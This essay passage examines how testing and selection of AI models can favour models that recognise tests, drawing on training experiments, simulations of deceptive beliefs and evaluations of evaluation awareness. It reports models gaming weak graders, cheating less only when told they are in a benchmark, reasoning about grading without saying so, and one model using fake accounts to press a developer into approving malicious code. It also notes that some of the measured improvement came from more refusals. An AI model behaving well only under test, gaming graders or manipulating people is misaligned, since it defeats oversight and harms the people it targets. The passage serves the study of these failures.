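The researchers trained two models with the same amount of computing. The first used only ordinary RL data, and the second used these conversations for 5 per cent of its data. They compared them on 53 evaluations that others had built independently of the training conversations. The second model did better on 44 of them, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and it did significantly worse on three evaluations. It did at least as well as the first model on tests of science, mathematics, programming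 and following instructions.

Two further experiments tested whether the effect extended to fields left out of training. A model trained on beneficial behaviour only in health conversations improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. Its score on a test of cheating at impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40, where higher means less cheating. Another model was trained on conversations from every field except health and science, and its health scores improved.

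The conversations alone didn't produce these gains. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, scores didn't improve significantly on any of the ten evaluations they checked, compared with seven when they rewarded the beneficial traits. This is strong evidence that changing the reward criterion can change a model's behaviour well beyond the tasks it trained on.

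Some of the improvement came from the new model refusing more often. It refused or partly refused 23.9 per cent of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2 per cent for the ordinary model. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent. But among requests that both models answered, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, so refusals can't explain the whole improvement.

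The new model might also have become better at recognising tests. To check this, Jagadeesh and colleagues looked separately at 16 evaluations built from real use of OpenAI's products. The model improved on 14 of them, and the average gain across all 16 was 3.6 points. The average gain on the other 37 evaluations works out at about 11.5 points. The difference could mean that part of the gain depends on prompts that look like tests, or that the two sets of evaluations measure different things. The researchers don't claim to have ruled out the possibility that the model recognises tests.

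The results also can't show why the model behaves better. Late versions of o3 became more honest when they believed their grader rewarded honesty, so a reward-seeker trained on these conversations might learn only that graders reward honest answers. It would then be honest wherever it expected honesty to be rewarded. Scoring good traits narrows the outer gap but can leave the inner gap intact.

### Throwing away the failures

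Developers can also test several versions of a model and discard those that fail. This is also selection, and it favours whatever passes the test. Suppose that 60 per cent of the candidates are sound, 35 per cent are visibly faulty, and 5 per cent are faulty but able to recognise the test and behave well during it.

| Candidates | Pass rate | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
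| Sound | 95% | 60% | 87.4% | 91.8% |
| Visibly faulty | 10% | 35% | 5.4% | 0.6% |
| Faulty but able to recognise the test | 95% | 5% | 7.3% | 7.6% |

The tests do a lot of good. The share of faulty candidates falls from 40 per cent to about 8 per cent. But at the start, there were 12 sound candidates for every one with a hidden fault, and after two rounds there still are. A hundred more rounds wouldn't change that. Each round multiplies the ratio by

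(pass rate of sound candidates) / (pass rate of candidates with hidden faults)

which here is 0.95/0.95, or 1.

A test that the third group can't always recognise would improve the ratio. If those candidates passed it only half the time, the ratio would rise from 12 to about 23 after one round and to about 82 after three. The later rounds have to catch candidates that got through the earlier ones, as with the fakers in a programme to breed friendly people.

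Testing can also lower the ratio of sound models to faulty ones. A sound model might report a mistake and lose marks, while a model with a hidden fault covers up the same mistake. If sound models pass each round 90 per cent of the time and faulty ones 99 per cent, ten rounds reduce the ratio from 12 to 4.6.

Retraining the failures carries a similar risk. Suppose developers start with 100 candidates and retrain the 35 visibly faulty ones until they pass. If 28 become sound and 7 only learn to recognise the test, there are now 88 sound candidates and 12 with hidden faults. The number of sound candidates has risen, but the ratio of sound candidates to those with hidden faults has fallen from 12:1 to about 7:1. To keep the ratio at 12:1, retraining would have to produce 12 sound candidates for every new one with a hidden fault. Tests can instead favour candidates that learn to recognise them,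 as happened with Ofria's organisms.

### Selecting beliefs by how they look

Eicher (2026) simulated this problem over many generations in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a signal (how good it looks in a test) and a true value (how much good or harm it does). Models whose beliefs have better signals are more likely to be copied into the next generation, while true value has no direct effect on selection.

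Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its signal is positive and its true value negative. The word implies no intention. If signal and value follow normal distributions centred on zero, with correlation ρ, the share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

That is 25 per cent when the correlation is zero and still about 10 per cent when it is 0.8. After selection, the share averaged 35 per cent in runs with no correlation and zero in runs with a perfect one. Selecting more strongly on the test made little difference to these final results.

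In a second set of simulations, beliefs came from three clusters: one beneficial, one nearly neutral, and one that was harmful but looked as good as the beneficial one. When the harmful cluster supplied 10 per cent of the beliefs, deceptive beliefs (those that look good but do harm) made up about 32 per cent by the end. That comparison exaggerates the growth, because the final figure also counts any deceptive beliefs from the other two clusters.

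Eicher then added mutation, which occasionally swapped one belief for another. Under strong selection, the average test score rose from 0.70 to 0.96, suggesting a large improvement, but the models' true value stayed slightly below zero.

The three remedies worked best together. Changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value when Eicher used it alone. Making the evaluators gradually better at telling good beliefs from bad ones reduced deception but also lowered test scores. Combining both with mutation raised true value and reduced deception without lowering test scores. Eicher didn't try the remedies in pairs, so it's unclear whether all three are necessary.

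These models are very simple. Beliefs act independently, and the simulated models can't recognise a test. Where evaluators improve, they do so because the program raises the correlation between signal and value. The simulations give a good reason to want better evaluators but don't show how to get them.

### When a model suspects a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests new models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) covers a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and other models. In 96 per cent of runs in one test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

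Suspecting a test doesn't prove bad intent. Someone who finds a wallet on a park bench may wonder about a hidden camera and hand it in anyway. A model can also have innocent reasons for suspicion, since its training data describes AI tests and many tests look artificial. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separately examine whether models can distinguish tests from real use and whether they tend to do so. Whether models behave differently when they make that distinction is another question.

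Good behaviour in such tests is weak evidence of how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 runs of a test. If the runs are representative of real use, developers can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves less than about 0.3 per cent of the time. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of them, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't. From those 40 runs, developers can be 95 per cent confident only that it misbehaves less than about 7 per cent of the time when it suspects nothing.

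Anthropic has tried to measure whether its models act differently when they suspect they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a method in which an investigator inspects a model's internal activity and a judge scores the evidence. In 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, the evidence linked the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

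A more direct method is to tell the model that it is in a test and see what changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that offers an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding one sentence saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating from 34 to 7 per cent. For the earlier Fable 5.1, cheating fell only from 57 to 53 per cent.

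These results are tentative and come from a few days' work, and the added sentence might also have signalled that somebody would object to cheating. But Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of peralice's purpose-built traps, while it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with a weak grader. peralice thinks the model lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. If so, much of its apparent honesty in the traps came from recognising them.

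Researchers can study the same models and still disagree about why their behaviour improved. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

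Bad behaviour is easier to interpret than good behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July test and found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model believes it is in a simulation.

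More realistic tests should help. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a tool that imitates the settings where people use models. Tests built from real use, such as OpenAI's 16 evaluations, are even more realistic. In the screening example, both kinds of test would lower the pass rate of candidates with hidden faults.

### What developers can do that evolution couldn't

Developers can change the criterion, and OpenAI's experiment shows how much that can achieve. But they have to notice what is wrong with the old score and find a better one.

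Testers can also look inside the network, which can reveal reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 often reasoned about grading without putting this into words. Yet Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. For example, GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems without writing down any working, including some that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

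Inspecting a model's internals is also a test. If developers discard every model in which they find a fault, the models they keep include those whose faults their instruments miss. Developers can avoid this problem by keeping an inspection out of training and selection, but then they can't use it to choose which model to release.

The developers' third advantage is that they can correct a model repeatedly, but Brown and Young's agents suggest one limit, since a new goal can leave an old one in place. OpenAI's results suggest another, which is that trained traits can be hard to remove. A prompt that told models to give harmful medical advice lowered the ordinary model's average health score from 0.40 to 0.14, but a model trained on good traits fell only from 0.46 to 0.34. This resistance helps when the traits are good, but Jagadeesh and colleagues warn that bad traits could become just as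 hard to remove.

Natural selection had an advantage over developers because it had no separate test environment. An animal couldn't leave more descendants by behaving well in a test and differently in real life. Developers can partly make up for this by continuing to measure models after release, on the tasks people give them, and withdrawing any that misbehave. However, they will discover some faults only after those faults have affected people.
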